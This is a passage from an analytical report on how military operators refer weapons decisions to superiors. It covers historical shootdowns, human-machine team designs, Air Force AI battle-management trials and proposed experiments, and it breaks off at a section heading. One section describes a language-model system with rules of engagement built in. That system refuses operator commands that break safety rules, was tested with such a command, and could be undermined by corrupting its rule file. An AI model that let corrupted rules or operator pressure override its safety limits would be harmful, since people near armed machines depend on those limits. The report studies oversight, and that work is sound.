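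In another case, the people who knew about a system's limits were not the ones operating it. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot's software became less precise when the computer ran for a long time. Technical specialists knew this and had developed a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. A crew unaware of the problem would have had no reason to ask a superior about it.

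### The superior has the same wrong information

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. About three minutes before he fired, the captain had asked his superior about the aircraft, and the superior had agreed.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the rules of engagement in force. US ships had to identify an aircraft positively before attacking it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A commander on the scene could declare a force hostile if there was no time to contact a superior. Rules revised after an Iraqi attack on the USS Stark in 1987 also stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. *The Fog of War*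 (Cox, 2018) recounts that in April 1988 President Ronald Reagan let US ships engage Iranian warships attacking neutral merchant vessels.

The crew of the Vincennes made two requests that morning. The first, at 06:39 GMT, was for permission to fire on Iranian gunboats, one of which had apparently shot at the ship's helicopter. The task force commander asked the crew to check that the boats were not leaving. They replied that the boats were approaching, and the commander gave permission at 06:41. The commander had asked a narrow question that people on the scene could answer, and the exchange took two minutes. The permission also committed the ship to a gun battle, which was still going on when the airliner took off six minutes later.

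At about 06:50, an operator on the Vincennes briefly picked up a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reported the approaching airliner as an F-14. The code may have come instead from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian flights shared. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and would have had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner.

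At about 06:51, the ship told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that it intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He was in port in Bahrain aboard a flagship whose data link for sharing radar tracks was not working. The flagship's operations office had airline schedules, but his staff had not plotted them in the room where they were following the battle. He had no time to verify the captain's report, so his agreement relied on it.

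The captain did not fire at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm an attack. When the aircraft came within about ten miles, he had less than a minute left to decide. By then, people in the combat information centre were giving him reports that contradicted the ship's computers. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded its radar data and what each operator's console could display, so investigators could compare the reports with the recordings.

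| What people on the ship reported or recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|
| A military code used by Iranian F-14s | Only the code that the control tower had given the airliner |
| A descent, to 7,800 feet in one operator's account | A steady climb to 13,500 feet |
| A speed of 445 to 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| A turn off the air route to attack | A course within the 20-mile-wide route, about three miles from its centre line |

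The false reports of a descent began in the last minute before the captain fired. When the task force commander agreed at 06:51, the aircraft was climbing through about 7,000 feet, and operators on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on their screens. The commander had asked about the movement of the boats, and if he had also asked whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he could have received an accurate answer. That answer might have cast doubt on the report of an attacking fighter, though a climbing aircraft could still have been hostile.

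Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He criticised the captain's main adviser on air threats for passing it on without checking his console. The adviser had testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one error was decisive, because little time was left and much else suggested an attack. If Crowe was right, a superior who corrected the altitude might not have prevented the shootdown.

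The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had better information. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of the crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian airliner and reporting this to the officer in charge of their combat centre, who did not remember hearing it. Command had just placed the Sides under the tactical control of the Vincennes, so its crew would have had to raise any doubt with a captain who was now their superior and was about to fire. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. Referring the decision to the flagship did not bring up the assessment made on the Sides or this officer's doubt.

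The superior's condition that the ship warn the aircraft did not help either. The Vincennes broadcast warnings on military and international distress frequencies, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* considers it doubtful that the pilot heard them, as he was probably listening to air traffic control. Even if he had heard them, he might not have realised they were for him. Fogarty's team noted that the standard warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft a ship was addressing. They also recorded that on 8 June a British Airways flight turned as a US warship had directed and came dangerously close to another civilian aircraft. A superior who attaches a cautious-sounding condition like this one may not know whether it will work.

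Some of the mistaken suspicion also came from higher command. The task force instructed ships to label every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crist later ordered this instruction corrected.

A second Patriot shootdown, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows how an extra step in the chain of command can fail. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on his work as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, which asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery could fire, so crews left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The computer could still trigger an engagement, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

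Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. A battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

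The officer at battalion had the same false track as the battery, so he could not correct the error. He also unintentionally gave what amounted to permission to fire. Better training might have prevented that mistake, as might separate commands for preparing a launcher and releasing a missile. Referral can work as a safeguard only if a superior can take part in a decision without accidentally authorizing fire.

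### Approval that comes too late

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. The units then needed specific approval from the Air Force's controlling authority for each engagement. Hawley writes that they often had too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrived, so the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

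No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the new rule's effect on missile defense was never tested. The Defense Science Board credited Patriot with eight successful engagements and one probable success against the nine missiles that had threatened defended areas. None of those missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Patriot launched nothing after the restriction, so all nine engagements took place under the earlier, looser arrangements, which had also led to the loss of two friendly aircraft and three aircrew. A commander choosing between the two rules had to weigh the protection of people on the ground against the danger to aircraft, which the two shootdowns had made much easier to see.

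The recorded times show why one approval procedure does not suit every threat. The Vincennes waited two minutes for permission to fire on the gunboats and opened fire two minutes later. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about one minute, so even a request handled as quickly as the one about the gunboats would have taken twice as long as they had. The task force commander answered the request about Flight 655 within roughly a minute, but this speed was part of the problem because it left him no time to check anything.

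Commanders could instead have allowed Patriot batteries to engage ballistic missiles immediately while requiring approval for anything the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile. This rule would probably have protected the Tornado if the battery's communications had worked, but not the F/A-18, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

### Firing without the required approval

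An operator may also ignore a requirement to ask. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the unit had recently moved and nobody had corrected its direction reference. Its tracking of aircraft was therefore off by 107 degrees, and the departing airliner appeared to be a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards the city.

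Iran's rules required the operator to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and obtain approval to fire, according to *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of a Canadian forensic analysis of the shootdown of a Ukrainian passenger plane. Iran's military had already cleared the airliner to depart. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reported that the operator notified command about the object, but Iranian official accounts indicate that he then fired without permission. He launched a second missile after seeing that the first had not destroyed the aircraft.

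Referral had a better chance of preventing the deaths in this case than in any of the others. The chapter *Command and Control Failures* notes that the military's coordination organisation had access to civilian radar and flight information for PS752. The operator lacked that information, which could have revealed the error in his display. If he had waited for an answer, someone might have matched the supposed attacker to an airliner that had just taken off.

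But superiors had probably missed earlier chances to notice the error. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian investigators judged that the operator had likely failed to align the unit properly, or to correct it during the six hours after its deployment. Nine other flights had left the same airport that morning. The investigators thought the operator and his superiors had very likely discussed some of them, and that a misalignment of this size should have been obvious to his immediate command. If so, the rule had led the operator to refer questions about wrongly located aircraft to his superiors, but nobody had worked out why the locations were wrong.

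The evidence for this case is weaker than for the Vincennes. Iran did not give the Canadian team enough information to determine where the coordination centre sat in the chain of command, and the story that an operator acted without permission also protects more senior people from blame. There is better evidence that the approval rule existed than about what the operator asked, whom he asked and whether anyone could have answered in time.

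### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In the best-known example of a person doubting a military computer, an operator did not pass on a warning as genuine. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American missile launch. Scharre's *Army of None* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation.

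The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide how to report the warning. He controlled what his superiors learned, but unlike the other referrals, his was not a request for permission to fire. Although the computer gave the data its highest reliability rating, he declined to report an attack, and the warning turned out to be false. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* credits his decision with averting nuclear war and uses the case to argue that people need a way to override autonomous systems.

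That may be too strong, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done. They might have waited for other sensors to confirm the launch. In 1979, a false warning of a major Soviet attack did go up the American chain of command. Ding attributes it partly to training data loaded into the warning system, and notes that the United States began preparing to retaliate. It did not launch missiles. A false alarm can therefore reach senior people without causing a war, though it puts them under severe pressure to decide quickly.

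In 1983, an operator's judgement kept wrong information from reaching people who would have had very little time to check it. A strict rule to report whatever the computer displayed would have removed that protection. But if the attack had been real, his decision would have left the leadership with even less time to respond. An operator could pass on both the warning and the reasons for doubting it, which would preserve the superiors' authority without presenting the computer's conclusion as a fact. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, gave their superior only the conclusion that the aircraft was an F-14.

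### How far the inquiries can be trusted

Investigators usually examine an incident because something went badly wrong, so published cases are a poor guide to how often referral works. Fogarty's team provides a rare count of ordinary encounters. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, US forces in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The count does not include how many of those encounters led a captain to consult a superior, so it cannot be used to calculate whether consultation reduced the risk of a mistaken attack.

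The cases here probably also underrepresent late approvals. When a missile destroys an airliner, people demand an inquiry, but a target that escapes while someone waits for permission may leave only an entry in a classified log. Most of these cases therefore involve people who fired when they should have waited, and they are not evidence that slow approval is a minor problem.

Early official accounts can be seriously wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first statements about Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, slower and inside the corridor. Crowe's account resembled what people in the ship's combat centre had believed. Without the recorded data, an inquiry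 might have concluded that the superior had approved a reasonable attack on a real threat.

Investigators also know the outcome of the decisions they review. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown, because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had fired at an aircraft. Hindsight may also affect Hawley's own view, since he had warned the Army about automation in 1992 and regarded the shootdowns as confirmation. However, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team agreed that his earlier paper had predicted them.

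Even with good records, people can draw different lessons from the same event. The CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) attributes the Vincennes shootdown to commanders having too much information to process, and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. Ding traces it further back, to officials and contractors who designed military software without enough advice from its users. Crowe's recommendations lend some support to both explanations. He wanted the large shared screen, which could not display altitude in real time, to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The captain might then have noticed the error himself, without needing a superior to find it.

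The age of these systems limits the comparison with current AI. Investigators could examine the criteria that Patriot's computer applied in 2003 and explain why the Tornado had met them. A machine-learning system may classify an aircraft or a person without providing reasons that an operator or a superior can check. Aegis in 1988 did not identify types of aircraft. Its tracking data were accurate, and people made the mistake when they interpreted and relayed the data. If software had also labelled the aircraft an F-14, the captain and the task force commander might have found the identification even harder to question.

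## Prototypes, experiments and surveys

In a laboratory or an exercise, researchers can put a team in a situation that its orders do not cover, knowing in advance what the right decision would be. Inquiries, by contrast, reconstruct a referral after the damage is done. Some researchers have built software that refuses an operator's command, and others have measured how readily people accept a machine's advice.

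### Building a referral step into a team

A team that refers decisions needs limits that software can check and a way to detect cases outside them. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, a message that gives the superior enough information to decide, and a way to carry out the answer.

In an invented example, an operator and an unarmed ground robot guard a checkpoint. The software might hold the operator's permission to follow cars in this form:

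| Part of the permission | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Follow a suspect car and film it |
| Area | Within 500 metres of the checkpoint |
| Period | 06:00 to 18:00 today |
| What cancels it | A crowd within 50 metres of the robot |
| Who may extend it | The company commander |
| What the robot does while waiting | Pulls off the road and keeps filming |

Software can easily detect that a car has crossed a 500-metre boundary by checking its position, or that a permission has expired by checking a clock. Detecting a crowd is harder because the software has to recognise one. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels to fool it. A rule that triggers referral when confidence is low would miss that case. Designers can add other triggers, such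 as disagreement between two sensors, and let the operator raise a doubt even when the software's confidence is high.

Stopping is not always safe, because a robot that halts in the road may block an ambulance. The US directive requires stopping or seeking operator input but does not settle when stopping is safe, so someone has to choose the default before the mission.

The request should state which limit the operator wants to exceed, when anyone last saw the car and how soon the chance will pass. It should also include the images behind any identification, since the commander in the Vincennes case received only the conclusion. However, Devitt cites research by Rydmark and colleagues indicating that descriptions of uncertainty can slow commanders down, because people dislike ambiguity. She suggests giving an estimate as a range, with the data behind it.

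When the company commander approves an action by radio, the robot's software still has the old limit. An operator who can change the limit could do so without approval, but if only headquarters can change it, a poor link may delay an approved action. The new permission should apply only in a set area and expire at a set time, so that the old limit returns automatically. It must also reach every program that checks the robot's orders, or one of them may block the approved action.

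### Dividing tasks as the situation changes

The Dutch research organisation TNO made an early attempt to describe such handovers systematically. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) drew up ten "team design patterns", or reusable ways of dividing tasks. They wanted people to make every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and machines to do the rest.

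In one pattern, the machine works alone until the person watching it notices a moral question and takes over. For example, a drone surveys an area at low altitude until civilians appear. The operator must then choose between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy, and may send the drone higher. In another pattern, the operator forbids low flight over civilians in advance. Other patterns let several people set limits in advance, combine advance limits with a last-minute human decision, or have the machine detect a moral question and refer it to a person.

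Van Diggelen and colleagues recommended making as many decisions as possible beforehand and using live control for adjustments, although people who decide early know less about the eventual situation. None of their patterns has the operator refer a decision to a superior during the mission, though a designer could add that step. They require an operator who takes over to be ready and to understand the situation, and the same requirement would apply to a commander who has been busy with something else.

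The researchers tried the approach on eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. The scenarios included a robot out of sight and a robot that had lost its network connection.

Some of the soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, because of the extra work. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what an unseen robot was doing. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit communication and suggested exercising more of the control in advance. The trial had only eight participants and did not measure mistakes, so it is useful mainly as a source of design ideas. It does suggest that soldiers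 would resist a referral system that required their approval for routine actions.

### Advance control directives

A system that is out of contact cannot receive a superior's answer. For such cases, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises a system's future actions. The proposal resembles the "meaningful human command" of Hepworth and colleagues.

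Devitt borrows the idea of the advance care directive from medicine, where patients use it to record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The military version would describe the system, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and state who is responsible for what. Finally, it would include safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine and rules for keeping records.

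The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as a defence against cyber attacks, so that people could follow each decision. They would speed it up for a vehicle that spends weeks underwater, so that nobody lost concentration. In the field, the system would compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios in the directive and act within the options the commander had authorised. It would send the commander its records once communications returned.

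These steps do not include asking for a new permission. That is reasonable for a torpedo that never regains contact, but a vehicle that comes up every few hours could send a request when it surfaces. A request would help in a case Devitt raises, where an autonomous vessel finds a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens and can assist them only by revealing its position. A commander who had not considered this beforehand might well want to decide personally.

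Devitt also warns that patients' conditions change quickly and that ample evidence shows medical directives fail to improve important outcomes. She responds that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not revise the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because a machine that follows its directive faithfully will do so even when events have made the plan outdated.

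Devitt's comparison with medical consent also applies to live referrals. A patient who consents after being given misleading information has not really made a choice. Similarly, a commander who approves an attack after seeing only the evidence in its favour has not exercised much judgement, even if the approval is formally valid. Devitt wants higher commanders to understand the directives of every system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use, though senior leaders would work from summaries. Whoever writes those summaries would then have some of the same influence as an operator who writes a request.

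### A language model with encoded ROE

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026) describes software with ROE built in. The software takes a command in ordinary language and directs simulated drones, ground vehicles and robots around a checkpoint with four gates.

When a command arrives, a search program compares its words with 30 written rules and selects the three that match best. The system gives these rules, the command and the current state of the machines to a language model, which produces a plan. A second copy of the same model, instructed to act as a judge, checks the plan against the rules before the machines receive it. After the machines move, the judge uses their reported positions to check whether the plan worked.

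Ten of the rules are ROE. They forbid lethal or violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, and require the system to try to calm a situation before using force. If it suspects that noncombatants are present, it may only observe and report. Under two others, which are especially relevant to referral, an operator's instructions "cannot override safety or ROE constraints", and the system must "default to defensive monitoring" if someone's intent is ambiguous.

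These two rules supply the limit and the safe default. Another rule forbids pursuit beyond the perimeter "without authorization", but the design has no step for sending a request to someone who could authorise it or for returning an answer. The operator in the earlier example would have to contact the company commander by other means, and someone would then have to rewrite the rule file. Solanki and colleagues recognise that an attacker might corrupt that file, which is a reason to be careful about who can change it.

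They tested four small language models with the same ten commands. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of successes, as the judge scored them:

| Type of command | Number | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown vehicle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery after a problem | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Several events at once | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
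| Policy test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

Under a stricter standard requiring every action and rule to be exactly right, Gemma still scored ten and LLaMA fell to seven. Gemma was also the fastest, averaging 4.17 seconds from command to completed mission, compared with 6.79 for Qwen. The models ran on an ordinary desktop processor, so a unit could plausibly run such checks without a link to a data centre.

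The perfect score is weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed on 26 per cent of commands would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The judge was also the same model as the planner, so both could make the same mistake. If the search program missed the relevant rule, neither might receive it. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Solanki and colleagues give Qwen a recall of 0.78, meaning that the evaluation identified 78 per cent of the truly successful missions, but two successes in ten cannot produce that number.

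More importantly for ROE, none of the ten commands involved using force. The explicit attempt to break a rule was an order to send every machine to the east gate, which would have left the other gates unguarded. This tests whether the software will refuse its operator, but an angry or frightened operator demanding that it fire would be a harder case. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what software could do now. A newer model would probably follow the written rules better, but someone with the authority to grant exceptions would still have to do so.

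### AI in air battle management

The US Air Force has tested newer tools with battle managers, who plan and coordinate air operations. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings them together with software companies for about two weeks at a time. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked several of the tools. Most of the published figures come from the Air Force.

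| Trial | Task | People without AI | With AI, or AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, mid-2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 16 minutes, three options | About 8 seconds, ten options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked planning tasks | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time |

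The DASH 2 row comes from the recollection of Robert Claude, a general, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Henley gives the more impressive official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reporting that the machines generated 30 times as many options as people, with about the same accuracy, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Claude cautioned that some options were not viable. In one kind of mistake, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

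More options can mean more work for whoever has to approve them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem, and a commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. The software therefore has to rank or discard most of them, which gives it considerable influence over what the commander sees.

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked alongside seven software teams. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported figures of 48 and 97 per cent but not the number of operators. The 97 per cent is the best tool's result and the 48 per cent is typical human performance, so part of the gap comes from comparing a best result with a typical one.

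The conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, said the organisers gave people unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, after about 20 pages of reading. People forgot details that the computer retained, and the company behind the best tool had reorganised the reading material so that its software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating these plans was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

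MASH is the most relevant of these trials to referral, because the battle managers had to plan actions they could not authorise. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber capability, but must "package the options for the general" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). The software identified possible actions against a target, matched capabilities to them and added the support each plan would need. The Air Force research laboratory's lead for the trial reported a remarkable rise in the volume and quality of plans in the second week (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*).

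This is close to automating the first half of a referral. One captain said his team had completed five or six taskings with the tool in the time it previously needed for one. If a general has to approve them all, five or six requests now arrive in the time one used to, and a queue may form at headquarters, as the earlier load calculation would predict. The published results do not include how long the general took to decide or whether the decisions were good.

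Later in 2026, the scenarios in a DASH experiment included "real-time changes in the rules of engagement", according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*. Edwards (2026) reported on this trial in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Changing the rules mid-scenario is a valuable test, because a tool can produce an excellent plan under a permission that has since been withdrawn. But the Air Force released no performance figures, so it is unclear how often crews or software worked from the old rules.

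### Accepting wrong advice

A person checking a machine's plan may rely on it too much, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias can leave an operator with no reason to refer a wrong identification to a superior, while algorithm aversion can lead to unnecessary referrals.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the answers before and after the advice showed who switched from right to wrong and who kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

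Kahn and colleagues had two competing predictions. Cadets might rely too much on algorithms, since officers expect fast wars and may not understand how AI fails. Alternatively, the cadets' education might make them more careful. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, which supported the second prediction. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

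Other explanations are possible. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, so national differences may have played a part. The public also took the test earlier, when people had less experience of AI. Of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited, 236 finished the survey, for a small bonus on their course grade. The survey took them a median of 12 minutes, in conditions very different from having a minute to decide what to do about a missile on the screen.

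Time pressure might therefore change the result, as the research that ARI cited suggests. People in DASH 3 worked under time pressure, but they also faced unfamiliar tasks and new data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the human error came from haste. It also did not test whether hurried people accepted bad plans from the tools.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that applies to battle management, the tool with 97 per cent viable plans could be harder to supervise than a mediocre one, because the reviewer would seldom find anything wrong but would still need to catch three bad plans in every hundred. A trial could deliberately insert three bad plans and count how many the operator and then the superior notice.

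Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the Vincennes crew had no identification from it to reject. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless use the case as an example of aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The War Zone recounts a clearer example from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

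### How many systems one operator can supervise

Van Diggelen and colleagues imagined teams with fewer than two robots per soldier, but they chose that ratio as part of the design and did not test a maximum. MASH measured how many planning tasks a crew could complete, which is different from watching several armed machines at once.

Referring decisions to a superior can reduce the number of machines one operator can supervise. Suppose each machine works alone for nine minutes and then needs its operator for one. An operator who moved between machines without a break could in theory supervise ten. If every intervention also required a three-minute wait for a superior, during which the operator had to keep watching the target, each intervention would take four minutes and the maximum would fall to three.

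| Share of interventions needing referral | Average attention for each intervention | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 10 machines |
| One in five | 1.6 minutes | 6 machines |
| All | 4 minutes | 3 machines |

A real operator would manage fewer, because several machines can need help at once and switching between scenes takes time. The loss would be smaller if the software or a colleague could watch the target during the wait. But the calculation suggests that a force cannot set the number of machines per operator separately from its approval rules. Tightening the rules halfway through a campaign, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003, could leave crews with more systems than they can safely watch.

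### Training people to supervise agents

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that forces should treat people who work with opaque, autonomous systems as "handlers", by analogy with dog handlers. A handler may not know why the animal behaves as it does, but learns through long practice when to rely on it and remains responsible for the result. Wood chose military AI as the hardest case partly because soldiers often have little chance to seek outside help.

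Wood draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking account of nearby civilians. A handler who understood this could trust its aim and still refer an attack near a market to a superior. Wood's argument is philosophical and includes no trial of such training, so it is not yet known whether handlers would recognise more of the cases that need referral.

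Existing military briefings offer a more immediate method. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two kinds. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission. Both let the commander correct misunderstandings before the mission begins.

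A team with autonomous systems could use the same briefings to rehearse referral. The operator would explain which actions the ROE permit, what would cancel the permission and who could extend it. The commander could then describe a difficult case, such as a target that moves beside a school, and ask what the operator and the machine would each do. This would take minutes and would reveal whether an operator mistakenly believed that an available mode was authorised.

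Superiors need practice too, and Devitt wants commanders of autonomous systems to learn probabilistic reasoning, the causes of machine errors and the conditions under which a system halts. She cites findings that training people to handle uncertain information without time pressure can help them decide faster under pressure. A commander who had practised with blurred images and incomplete reports might therefore answer an operator more quickly without simply accepting the software's recommendation.

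### What soldiers and officers think

People who have to refer decisions may evade a rule they think pointless, so their opinions matter. According to Kahn and colleagues, surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some groups of military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This suggests support for human oversight, but the summary does not specify which rank should provide it.

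A week after their virtual mission, the eight Dutch participants discussed their values in a workshop. They wanted robots to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible, and they associated responsibility with the chain of command. One said care should always come before speed. The participants expected trust in the machines to grow slowly and disappear quickly. These views are compatible with referral in principle, though the same soldiers had objected to approving too many of the robots' actions.

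An officer who agrees in a survey that "a human should make the final decision" might mean the operator, a battalion commander or a minister. A more useful question would describe one event, such as an armed drone's target crossing a boundary when the operator expects two civilian casualties, and ask who should decide. Researchers could vary the number of casualties, the time available and the reliability of the link, and offer a choice of ranks. They should put the same cases to operators and senior officers, because each group may think the decision belongs to them.

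### Testing referral above the operator

The trials by Solanki, van Diggelen, Kahn and their colleagues all stop at the operator, and the Air Force's published results stop at the plans that reach the general. A test of referral itself would have to include the superior, with real work to do and other requests to answer. It could divide teams at random into four groups and give them the same simulated targets:

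| Group | Who makes the doubtful decision | What the group adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | The operator, immediately | A starting point for comparison |
| B | The operator, after a fixed delay | The effect of waiting alone |
| C | A superior who sees what the operator sees | The effect of a second judgement |
| D | A superior with other sources of information | The effect of knowing more |

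Group B matters because the Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had merely waited. If B did as well as C, a compulsory pause would give the same benefit as referring the decision to a superior, without tying up a senior officer. If only D improved on B, the force should pay for better information at headquarters before requiring more approvals.

The researchers would count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately, since combining them would hide the trade-off. They should also record unnecessary referrals and cases that operators should have referred but did not. In some runs, civilians would enter the scene after the superior had approved the attack, to test whether the operator kept watching and held fire. Other runs would cut the link before the superior's answer arrived, or change the ROE while a request was waiting.

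Such an experiment would need far more people than the Dutch trial. If operators alone chose wrongly in 10 per cent of cases and referral reduced this to 4 per cent, researchers would need about 280 decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need more decisions than this because one operator's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 20 decisions per operator and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 41 operators, or 164 in all, plus the superiors.

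Armed forces already run exercises that could be used for this. Madison and colleagues describe US Army staff exercises in which a headquarters practises exchanging information and issuing orders without deploying the whole unit, and larger simulations against a live opponent. Researchers could add doubtful cases to these exercises and record what happened to each request. Trained staff who knew they were being watched might answer more promptly than usual, so the exercise should run long enough for them to get tired and for the requests to become routine.

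## Reports from current wars

Since 2022, armed forces have used AI-enabled systems to find and attack targets in several wars. None of the governments involved has published its rules of engagement (ROE) for those operations, so outsiders have to rely on officials' speeches, leaks to journalists, the manufacturers and the remains of weapons. These sources seldom cover the same part of a decision.

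### How a target reached a commander in Iran

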